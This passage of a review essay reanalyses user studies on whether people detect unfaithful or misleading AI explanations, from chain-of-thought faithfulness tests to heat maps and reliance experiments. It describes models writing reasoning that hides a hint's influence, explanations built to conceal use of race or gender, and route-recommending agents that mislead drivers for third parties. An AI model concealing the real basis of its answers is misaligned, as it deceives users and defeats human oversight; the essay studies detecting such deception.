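### Mistakes in short solutions

People do much better when the reasoning is short and they can check every step. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. The solutions averaged about four steps. Fifty people recruited through university classes had to choose the step with the error or say there was none.

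When the solution was ordinary step-by-step text, readers identified the faulty step in 95.5% of the flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound ones. Treating the first figure as a hit rate gives a d′ of about 3.1. The true value may be higher, because readers who noticed a fault but chose the wrong step counted as misses.

The same problems were harder to check in other formats. When solutions set out a plan before carrying it out, readers found the faulty step only 57.1% of the time and flagged 19.2% of sound solutions, giving a d′ of about 1.05. When solutions divided the problem into smaller ones, the rates were 90.5% and 20.8%, and d′ was about 2.1.

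Readers were poor judges of which format helped them. More people preferred the format with a plan (26%) than ordinary step-by-step text (22%). The format that divided the problem was the most popular choice for locating errors, though it produced the most false alarms.

Each person judged each format once in this task, so the two rates for each format are together based on at most 50 judgments. The difference between ordinary text and the format with a plan is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences could be due to chance. Lim and colleagues also kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. These were probably easier than average for both readers and the model.

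Most importantly, the experiment included no planted omissions, although readers could choose "missing reasoning step" as the type of error. The high d′ therefore applies to mistakes that a reader can find by repeating a calculation or looking back at the problem. This is encouraging for a reviewer checking a dose calculation, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would notice the influence of the professor's hint.

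Lim and colleagues also asked readers which step led most directly to the answer, and readers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the formats. This question had no answer key, so the study couldn't show who was right.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy and colleagues did create an answer key for a similar question, and they based it on tests of how the model behaved rather than on the quality of its reasoning. Their experiment therefore comes closer to testing faithfulness than the others.

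The reasoning came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solving grade-school maths problems. The researchers split it into sentences, chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again with the randomness in its word choice turned off. A language model then rated how similar the old and new versions were in meaning, from 1 to 10. If the meaning changed substantially, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as a cause of the target.

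The test had 50 questions, each offering four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause of the target sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that cause. Eighty people answered every question, giving 4,000 responses.

Participants picked the right option out of four 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The measure d′ describes how far the right option stands out from the others, and 29% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.15. A d′ of 1 would have given about 55%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%.

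Rushing doesn't seem to explain the low scores. People spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who took longer on a question were no more likely to get it right. People with a background in science or mathematics scored 28%, compared with 30% for everyone else.

Combining people's answers helped only a little. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that sentence was the right answer on 10 (40%). The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 equals 42%.

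The average also hides a large difference between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek's reasoning (d′ of about 0.45) but only 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. People must have been drawn to the wrong sentences in Qwen's reasoning. The test used only 50 questions, so both scores might change considerably with a new set.

### Is deleting a sentence a fair test?

Deleting a sentence is an odd way to test whether it caused a later one, as some of the questions show. In one problem, the model works out the price of 16 drinking glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The most popular choice for the cause was the sentence that calculates the discounted price, but the official answer was the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see". Without those words, the model went straight to stating the total. Perhaps it had been almost equally likely to check its work or to finish,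 so even a trivial change could affect which it did.

The test can also miss a sentence that the model used. In another problem, the number of sheep in Charleston depends on two facts: Seattle has 20 sheep, and Charleston has four times as many. Most readers chose the sentence with the second fact, but the official answer was the sentence with the first. The model repeats the second fact just before the target sentence, so deleting the sentence that readers chose would still leave that fact in the text. A reader who said that the model needed both facts would have understood the arithmetic but could still have been marked wrong.

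Evidence also suggests that sensitivity to deletions differs from faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* examined a score that measures the average change in the probability of a model's final answer when researchers remove each reasoning step. A larger change is supposed to indicate more faithful reasoning. The study compared this score with two experts' labels for the reasoning in *FaithCoT-Bench*, a collection by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025). The score tended to be higher for reasoning the experts considered unfaithful. Used as intended, it had an area under the ROC curve of 0.349, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

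A model that has solved a problem can often recover when a step is removed, which could explain the reversal. A model justifying an answer it couldn't derive may depend more on the words it has written. The reversal also appeared when researchers had used a hint to change the model's answer, so the experts' labels aren't its only cause. According to Young, Parcalabescu and Frank found that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data.

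This doesn't refute Levy and colleagues, because they measured how deleting a sentence affected a later sentence, not the final answer. They also told participants to look for a sentence whose absence would make the model write something significantly different, so everyone had the same well-defined task, even if the definition of a cause was unusual.

But the objection does narrow what the experiment proves. Levy and colleagues measured whether readers can predict the effect of deleting a sentence, which is narrower than their conclusion that readers' understanding of the text differs fundamentally from the model's process. Even someone who understood the text perfectly might do badly if the effect of deleting "Okay, let's see" depends on something inside the model that the text doesn't reveal. Participants also didn't have to separate faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, so their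 d′ of 0.15 for choosing sentences doesn't measure how well people can flag unfaithful explanations.

### Experts who label unfaithfulness

Shen and colleagues asked people to judge unfaithfulness itself. They collected more than 1,000 pieces of written reasoning from four models on questions of logic, mathematics, biology and general fact. Two experts in language-model reasoning labelled each piece as faithful or unfaithful and, if it was unfaithful, marked the steps that made it so.

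The experts first worked separately, then discussed every case where they disagreed or had low confidence. They checked each other's labels again and discarded cases they couldn't settle. For the final labels, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across the four subjects. The discussions and discards almost guaranteed high agreement, so we can learn little from these figures about whether two reviewers working alone would flag the same explanations.

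The two experts could agree and still both be wrong, because they had no record of what had caused each answer. They looked instead for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps and justifications that seemed to start from the conclusion. If a smooth explanation left out a decisive influence, both experts could call it faithful. Shen and colleagues recognise this problem and plan to compare these signs with evidence from inside the models.

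Cases labelled unfaithful were also much more likely to have wrong answers. In the version that *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* analysed, 233 of the 340 unfaithful cases had wrong answers, compared with 281 of the 963 faithful ones. Someone who flagged every wrong answer as unfaithful without reading the reasoning would have a hit rate of 69%, a false-alarm rate of 29% and a d′ of 1.03.

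Models may give unfaithful explanations more often when they are wrong, or wrong answers may have made the experts more suspicious, as seems to have happened with participants in the moral-reasoning experiment. Either way, a reviewer who knows the subject could score well against these labels by spotting wrong answers. To find out whether people can detect unfaithfulness, researchers would need to look separately at cases where the answer is right.

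### Why omissions matter most

An explanation that conceals the real cause of an answer usually does so by omitting it. For example, an argument that never mentions the professor conceals the professor's influence without denying it. Hint experiments can exaggerate how common omission is, since they mostly check whether the explanation mentions the hint and would miss other kinds of unfaithfulness. But the experts who worked with Shen and colleagues looked for a wider range of signs, and the two most common, skipped steps (24.36%) and selective explanation (19.74%), are both forms of omission.

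Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in unaltered reasoning. Omissions were the most common flaw in the output of the proprietary models they examined, and also the flaw that people detected least.

Omissions are hard to see because nothing on the page is wrong. A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and a hallucination by comparing a sentence with the image. But to catch an omission, the reader has to work out what a complete explanation would contain and notice that part is missing. Every explanation leaves out a great deal, including many steps that any reader can supply, so a gap is weak evidence of a fault. In signal detection terms, the distributions for complete and incomplete explanations overlap heavily.

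Omissions are easy to detect when the complete text is available. Park and colleagues used ROSCOE, an automatic tool, to compare each altered text with its original. Its measure of missing steps shifted by 2.38 standard deviations for omissions, so the deletions were far from subtle. But a reviewer has no original to compare with, and a model that leaves out the cause of its answer may never have written a fuller version.

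The d′ of 0.75 probably overstates how well people can detect an omitted cause, at least when they judge from the explanation alone. In the moral-reasoning experiment, the researchers removed a sentence that the argument needed, which left a gap in the reasoning. Deleting the label's figure from the dose calculation would also leave a gap, because an attentive reader could ask where the 300 mg came from. But the argument that the recommended dose is 20 mg per kilogram, so the child needs 400 mg, has no missing step. A reader with the label can show that the figure of 20 mg per kilogram is false and the answer is wrong, but not that the professor influenced it.

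*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* gives a real example of unfaithful reasoning that reaches the correct answer. A small Llama model chose option E on an algebra problem. When given a hint pointing to the correct option, B, the model switched to B and wrote a coherent derivation of it without mentioning the hint. Checking the algebra would not have revealed that the hint had changed the model's answer.

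A reviewer with the prompt could see the hint in these cases, but some influences aren't in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the written reasoning showed no sign of it. It also reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found models answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" A reviewer would have to see both answers to notice the inconsistency.

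## Detecting misleading explanations of image and tabular models

Researchers who study classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, can often control what a model bases its answer on. If they train an image classifier to judge bone age from a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray, they know that a faithful heat map should highlight the tag. In some of their user studies, people see a reasonably accurate explanation that reveals a defect in the model, which they should notice, while in others they see a false explanation.

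### Explanations that expose a defective model

In 2016, an early demonstration with LIME showed that a classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether users would notice such a shortcut. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions, and heat maps made by one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

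With two of the methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With the third, it was 3 for both models. Most people said the defective model's heat maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users were unsure about the defective model. That seems a little pessimistic for the first two methods, since a drop from 4 to 2 is large on a five-point scale, but medians can't be converted into d′.

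People more firmly rejected other defective models, such as one trained on wrong labels. They rejected that model mainly because its predictions were wrong, which anyone who knows dog breeds can see without a heat map. When a model relies on a shortcut that produces right answers, people can't detect the problem from its predictions.

A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model. The researchers warned one group that the models might rely on shortcuts. Besides heat maps, they tested a ranking of the most influential training images and TCAV, which scores how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as a striped pattern. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale.

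| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that people rejected the defective model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. But with TCAV, the warning lowered the median ratings of both models by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. In signal detection terms, the warning may have made people more willing to reject any model without making them better at telling the two apart, though medians are too coarse to settle this.

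The heat maps were part of the difficulty. The researchers compared them with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, in this case a tag added to the image, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. Another method's maps scored 0.71 and 0.76 respectively, so they highlighted the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. Even careful study of such maps tells people little about whether the model relies on the tag. Someone who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where the map can't highlight it.

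Showing people the whole model doesn't necessarily help either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a simple model that predicted house prices from a few features. People who could see how the model weighted each feature were worse at noticing its large mistakes than people who saw only its predictions, perhaps because the extra detail overloaded them.

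### Explanations built to deceive

A company may have reasons to hide how its model works. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) gives the example of an insurer that uses private health information where the law forbids it. The information helps predict costs, so the insurer gains by using it and omitting it from its explanations to applicants.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this kind of concealment in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020), using cases from law and criminal justice. Their model used prohibited features such as race and gender, and the explanations hid this. According to Schneider and colleagues, users came to trust explanations that were misleading but closely matched the model's decisions. Such a match is possible because permitted features can correlate with prohibited ones. For example, an explanation based on postcode may predict most of the model's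 decisions even though the model actually used race.

Schneider and colleagues ran an experiment with film reviews. A classifier labelled each review positive or negative, and the explanation highlighted the words that supported the label. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted words that supported the new label. They recruited 200 people on Mechanical Turk and kept 140 after removing those who rushed or always gave the same answer. Each person rated whether 25 labels were correct, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

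The average rating was 3.74 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, with a d′ of 0.16 if the ratings had a standard deviation of about one point. The classifier labeled only 87% of reviews correctly, so some original labels were wrong and some reversed ones were right. Correcting for this raises d′ only to about 0.2.

This performance is surprisingly poor, because the fault was a wrong label, and participants could usually have judged the label by reading the full review on the screen, without the highlighting. Some probably skimmed. Everyone who saw a reversed label also saw highlighted words, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanations contributed.

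Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, did make this kind of comparison, but with route planning instead of a classifier. Fifty people chose a route on a map that showed each option's travel time. A software agent then recommended a route, and they chose again. The agents served someone else's interests, such as those of a shop owner who pays to have drivers pass the shop, and usually recommended slower routes.

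One agent gave a long, truthful but irrelevant account of how route planning works, and another compared its route only with worse ones. Each changed people's choice more than 43% of the time. An agent that recited general formulas did so 15% of the time, and one that flattered the driver did so 18% of the time. The baseline agent also made a bad recommendation, but it gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table ranked by speed. It changed people's choice 10.7% of the time.

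Of the 50 people, 44 switched at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 78% chose one of the two most successful deceivers. The gap of more than 30 points between these agents and the plain one is large, but the ranked table also made the slower route easier to recognise. Masters and colleagues didn't include an honest agent either, so d′ can't be calculated from their figures.

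### What a detector needs to know

Schneider and colleagues also proved two results about when a person or machine can detect this kind of deception. The first is that some deception is undetectable without knowledge of the subject. Suppose a model sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and a deceiver swaps every label and supplies explanations that fit the swapped labels. An honest model trained on swapped labels would produce the same labels and explanations, so a detector that sees only these outputs can't tell the deceiver from the honest model. The detector needs to know what a cat is, perhaps from a few correctly labelled pictures.

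The second result gives a condition under which a detector can expose a hidden feature. For example, a lender's explanations might always give gender a weight of zero. If the model approves one applicant and rejects another who differs only in gender, then gender must have affected the decision and the explanations are false. But the lender's records may not contain such a pair, and testing every possible applicant would take too long. The chance of finding a pair grows with the number of decisions the detector can examine.

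The two results call for different kinds of knowledge. An experienced loan officer can tell when the stated reasons would not justify a refusal. But if the reasons would justify it, the officer can't tell from experience that gender decided the case. To find that out, the officer needs to compare other decisions or rerun the model with one fact changed. Schneider and colleagues therefore recommend laws that give auditors access to the model.

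The researchers also built automatic detectors and trained one on labelled examples that included the text, the highlighting and the reported label. Its accuracy rarely exceeded 60% (a d′ of about 0.5) when they had distorted the explanations only slightly, but rose above 90% (a d′ of at least 2.6) once the distortion passed a certain size.

Another detector needed no labelled examples. The researchers trained 35 imitation models on the suspect model's reported decisions, then checked whether the suspect model's explanations stood out from those of the imitations. This check squares each deviation, so it detects one omitted important word more easily than two omitted words that are each half as important. Both detectors learned from many cases, whereas a reviewer often judges a single explanation.

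### When experts recognise the right answer

Knowledge of a subject may even distract people from whether an explanation is faithful. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, separated an explanation's faithfulness from its agreement with what experts already know. They asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers. In one task, the classifiers distinguished pneumonia from pneumothorax on chest X-rays.

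Each explanation combined a heat map with a faithfulness score. The map highlighted either the medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, and the score was very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The researchers told participants what the score meant and that every model was 97% accurate. Participants rated each model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each change in the explanation raised the average rating for the X-rays.

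| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, high faithfulness score | 1.81 | 0.23 |
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant, low faithfulness score | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| High faithfulness score instead of low, relevant area | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| High faithfulness score instead of low, irrelevant area | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The doctors' trust depended mainly on whether the heat map agreed with medical knowledge. One wrote that the heat maps were "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness scores. Relying on the map makes sense when the score is high, because a medically sensible map then shows that the model used the right part of the lung. But a map with a low score gives almost no information about the model, so the doctors should have ignored it. A medically sensible map still raised their trust by 1.11 points when the score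 was low, compared with 1.81 points when it was high.

A short lesson seems to be enough to produce this habit. After the researchers taught the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies, the students also trusted models more when the maps highlighted the right features. Highlighting the right features raised their ratings by 1.5 points when the faithfulness score was high and by 1.05 points when it was low.

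Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is weak. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was statistically significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies they had not learned to identify. In the X-ray task, the students hardly responded to either property. The samples were small, with 17 doctors left in the X-ray analysis after exclusions. Each combination of map and score also appeared with only one image, so differences between the images could have affected the results.

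The score showed unfaithfulness in this experiment, so nobody had to detect it. People usually have no such score in ordinary work, and a doctor who sees a medically sensible map has even less reason to doubt that it reflects the model.

### Chest X-rays with imperfect explanations

Doctors can still use their knowledge to judge whether an AI's answer is right, and explanations sometimes help them do this. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays. The participants had training in reading X-rays but were not radiologists. For each image, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants said whether the finding was absent, possibly present or definitely present.

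Participants saw 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation, or both. Three radiologists had rated how medically correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. Kayser and colleagues point out that these ratings don't measure faithfulness.

Written explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's suggestion. Participants agreed with it 67.3% of the time when they saw only text, and an average of 63.8% of the time in the other conditions. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy with only text was 6.2 points lower than with a heat map and 7.3 points lower than with text and a heat map together. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, accuracy with only text was 6.6 points higher than with a heat map. Averaged over all the images, accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. These results are consistent with text making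 people need stronger evidence before they reject the AI's advice.

The effect of an explanation's quality depended on whether the AI was right. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. In another, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and highly rated explanations persuaded participants to agree. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was comparatively correct, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

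An explanation therefore helped most when its quality matched that of the advice. In these cases, showing text and a heat map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit, although participants ranked it highest on average. They ranked heat maps alone last, just below no explanation.

This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's point that explanations can help people catch wrong answers without being faithful. Explanations may not help if a model explains its mistakes as convincingly as its correct answers.

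### Wrong explanations for right answers

A wrong explanation can also do harm when the answer is right, because people may reject the answer or learn something false. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reported that people using a video-recognition system made more errors with inaccurate explanations than with none.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations. Participants first took a bird identification test. They then named the species in each of 12 photographs, three for each combination, before and after seeing an AI's answer and explanation. An explanation counted as wrong if it didn't fit the species the AI had named, such as a description of a white belly and grey head for a cerulean warbler.

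According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially those who knew little about birds. Knowing about birds helped because the fault was a false statement about a bird, which an expert can recognise. That knowledge would not expose an explanation that described the bird correctly but misreported what the model had based its output on.

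Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied what people learn from wrong explanations. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group of 40 worked alone, and three groups of 40 received advice from GPT-4o. One of these three got no explanation with the advice, one got a correct explanation, and one got a wrong explanation. The advice itself was always right, but the wrong explanations attributed features visible in the picture to the wrong style. Afterwards, everyone classified more buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

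| Help received | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people shown wrong explanations were significantly less accurate than people shown correct ones, but not significantly less accurate than people given advice alone. This experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the 2020 finding that bad explanations are worse than none.

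The advice was always right, so every departure from it was a mistake. People departed from it 14.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 7.5% of the time when it was correct. If we treat each departure as a judgment that the explanation was wrong, these rates give a d′ of about 0.36. This measure is rough because the two groups contained different people and nobody asked them to judge the explanations. Noticing a bad explanation could also reduce accuracy, because people who responded by rejecting the answer made an error.

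The evidence of lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, Spitzer and colleagues write that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task themselves. But in the later test without help, the difference between people who had seen wrong explanations and those who had seen correct ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.085), and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that the data don't support their hypothesis. People who had seen wrong explanations still scored 11.2 points higher than in a test before the task, compared with 13.7 points for those who had seen correct ones.

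The clearest sign of harm was in people's descriptions of the styles. People shown wrong explanations scored significantly lower than those given advice alone, but not significantly lower than those shown correct explanations. The wrong explanations may have taught people false reasons for a style's name, even as they learned to name the style from the AI's correct labels.

### How much unfaithfulness matters

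Most of these experiments compared clearly right explanations with clearly wrong ones, but Baer and colleagues varied faithfulness by degrees. They simulated an AI that sorted line charts into two classes by the shape of one region, so they knew exactly what determined each decision. Two hundred people saw charts with a highlighted region that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on their group. The charts had no real-world meaning, so nobody could use knowledge of the subject.

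Participants predicted the AI's decisions for 20 charts with feedback and then for 20 more without it. Their predictions in the second set were less accurate with 70% or 55% overlap than with 100%. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% made no further difference, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With lower overlap, fewer people predicted the decisions accurately, rather than everyone doing slightly worse.

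Even with perfect highlighting, only some people predicted the AI much better than chance, and some of those still described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used. People also rated the explanations and their own understanding, though they weren't asked to flag faulty explanations. These ratings were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. With less faithful highlighting, people who felt they understood the AI predicted it no better than others.

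## How explanations change reviewers' willingness to accept an answer

People usually become more willing to accept a language model's answer when the model explains it, whether the answer is right or wrong. Explanations are much less reliable at helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the best-known findings look different once we use the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers to calculate d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, and c, which measures their overall tendency to accept or reject answers.

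In the experiments below, the fault to detect is a wrong answer rather than an unfaithful explanation. Rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

### Five ways of presenting the same answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave 125 people hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about a problem but seldom solve it themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

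The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's full written reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning by a different model. The last two groups saw text written after the answer. One group's text argued that the answer was right, and the other's gave reasons for and against it. The table shows how often each group rejected answers, with d′ and c calculated from those rates.

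| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Written reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people told right answers from wrong ones about as well with written reasoning (sensitivity 0.57) as with two-sided arguments (0.54). The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation improved this ability and that written reasoning persuaded people without informing them. The two groups differed mainly in bias, because people who read the reasoning demanded more evidence before rejecting an answer.

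Both the two-sided group and the summary group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone, but the researchers' argument depends on the claim that only the two-sided group did. This is also a poor test of sensitivity, because readers who become more willing to accept answers will reject fewer of both kinds, which can hide an improvement in telling them apart. That may have happened with the written reasoning, where rejections of right answers fell by almost 15 points while rejections of wrong answers did not change.

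However, any of these differences could be due to chance. Each d′ has a standard error of about 0.18, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 0.26. The d′ gap of 0.42 between written reasoning and the answer alone is 1.6 times that. The criterion gap of 0.20 between written reasoning and two-sided arguments is about 1.5 times its standard error. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person gave eight answers and people differ in how readily they reject things. To detect a d′ difference of 0.42 reliably, the study would have needed roughly three times as many people.

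The difference in bias could still matter. Suppose, as in the earlier example with Amira and Ben, that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. For every 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the weighted errors would total 295 with written reasoning and 267 with two-sided arguments. Rejecting every answer unread would bring the total to only 100. With sensitivity this low, neither kind of explanation makes people a useful check when misses are so much worse than false alarms.

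### Arguments for and against

A two-sided explanation should make people more cautious, since half of it gives reasons to doubt the answer. It improves their judgment only if those reasons are stronger when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

An example from Palod and colleagues shows why an argument against an answer may not help readers judge whether the answer is right. R1 had correctly evaluated an integral by using the symmetry of the function. The argument against this answer listed mistakes that someone could make with this method, such as treating an even function as odd, forgetting a factor of one half, or getting the sign wrong in a later step. R1 had made none of them, and the argument contained no claim that it had. A model can write a list like this about almost any calculation. If its lists are equally good for right and wrong answers, they lower the reader's criterion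 for calling an answer wrong but leave d′, the reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, unchanged.

An objection would be more useful if it specified the error in a particular line, because the reader could then check that line instead of the whole solution. The d′ of 0.54 suggests that some of the arguments may have contained such information, but the group that read only the argument in favour reached 0.44, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish between these values.

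Evaluative AI, a related design that Tim Miller proposed in 2023, has also had disappointing results. The system supplies evidence about the possible answers without recommending one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found in a behavioural experiment that this design didn't improve people's decisions compared with no AI or other kinds of AI help. People also took significantly longer than those who worked alone or received only a recommendation. Because the design differs from a two-sided argument about an answer already on the screen, the result doesn't refute the use of such arguments, but it is a reason to run a larger trial before relying on them.

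### More acceptance, with little gain in judgment

The worry that explanations make people accept AI answers too readily predates today's language models. Bansal and colleagues tested it in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021). According to *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, they found that AI recommendations improved people's performance but explanations did not improve it further. Palod and colleagues cite the same paper as finding that explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

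In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency with answers from a language model. They asked 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. The answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

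| Added to the answer | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Right answers rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

A negative d′ means people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This happened because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer usually seemed more plausible. The differences between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

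Adding only an explanation raised the criterion by 0.25, about three times the standard error of that difference, and changed d′ by 0.17, about one standard error. Adding only sources raised d′ by 0.49 and left the criterion almost unchanged. These standard errors treat every answer as independent, but the contrast between the two is large enough that a more careful calculation probably wouldn't remove it.

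Participants' comments suggest why the criterion moved. Twenty-eight wrote that they had departed from the AI's answer when it came without an explanation, and one said that the lack of an explanation made the answer "too hard to trust". They seem to have treated a missing explanation as a warning, but the researchers had removed explanations from right and wrong answers alike, so a missing one was not evidence of an error. An explanation also made people less curious. When the answer was right and had no sources, they would have asked a follow-up question in 71% of cases without an explanation and 28% with one.

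Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the AI answered yes and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 16.7% when the explanation was consistent and about 27% when there was none. A contradiction roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of having an explanation, but made people little more likely to reject the answer than if they had seen no explanation. Park and colleagues' readers noticed 69% of contradictions when asked to look for errors, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants were trying to answer a question, and most accepted an answer that the figures beneath it disproved. With only three such explanations, though, the topics of those questions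 could account for part of the difference.

Longer explanations also make people more confident in a model's answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. One set of experiments used responses of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the middle versions had 24 to 34. The shortest, at about nine words, stated the answer and the model's level of confidence without giving reasons.

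Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than none. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.14 and 0.25, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra length changed only the criterion, which is the threshold for accepting an answer. Wording also affected confidence, as it did for Park and colleagues, and people were more confident when the model's wording expressed certainty.

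The models' explanations gave readers less information about which answers were wrong than the models' internal probabilities did. Steyvers and colleagues recorded the probability that each model assigned internally to its answer. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.75 to 0.78 (a d′ of roughly 1), compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 (a d′ of about 0.35) for people who read the models' ordinary explanations. When people replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

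### Persuasive style

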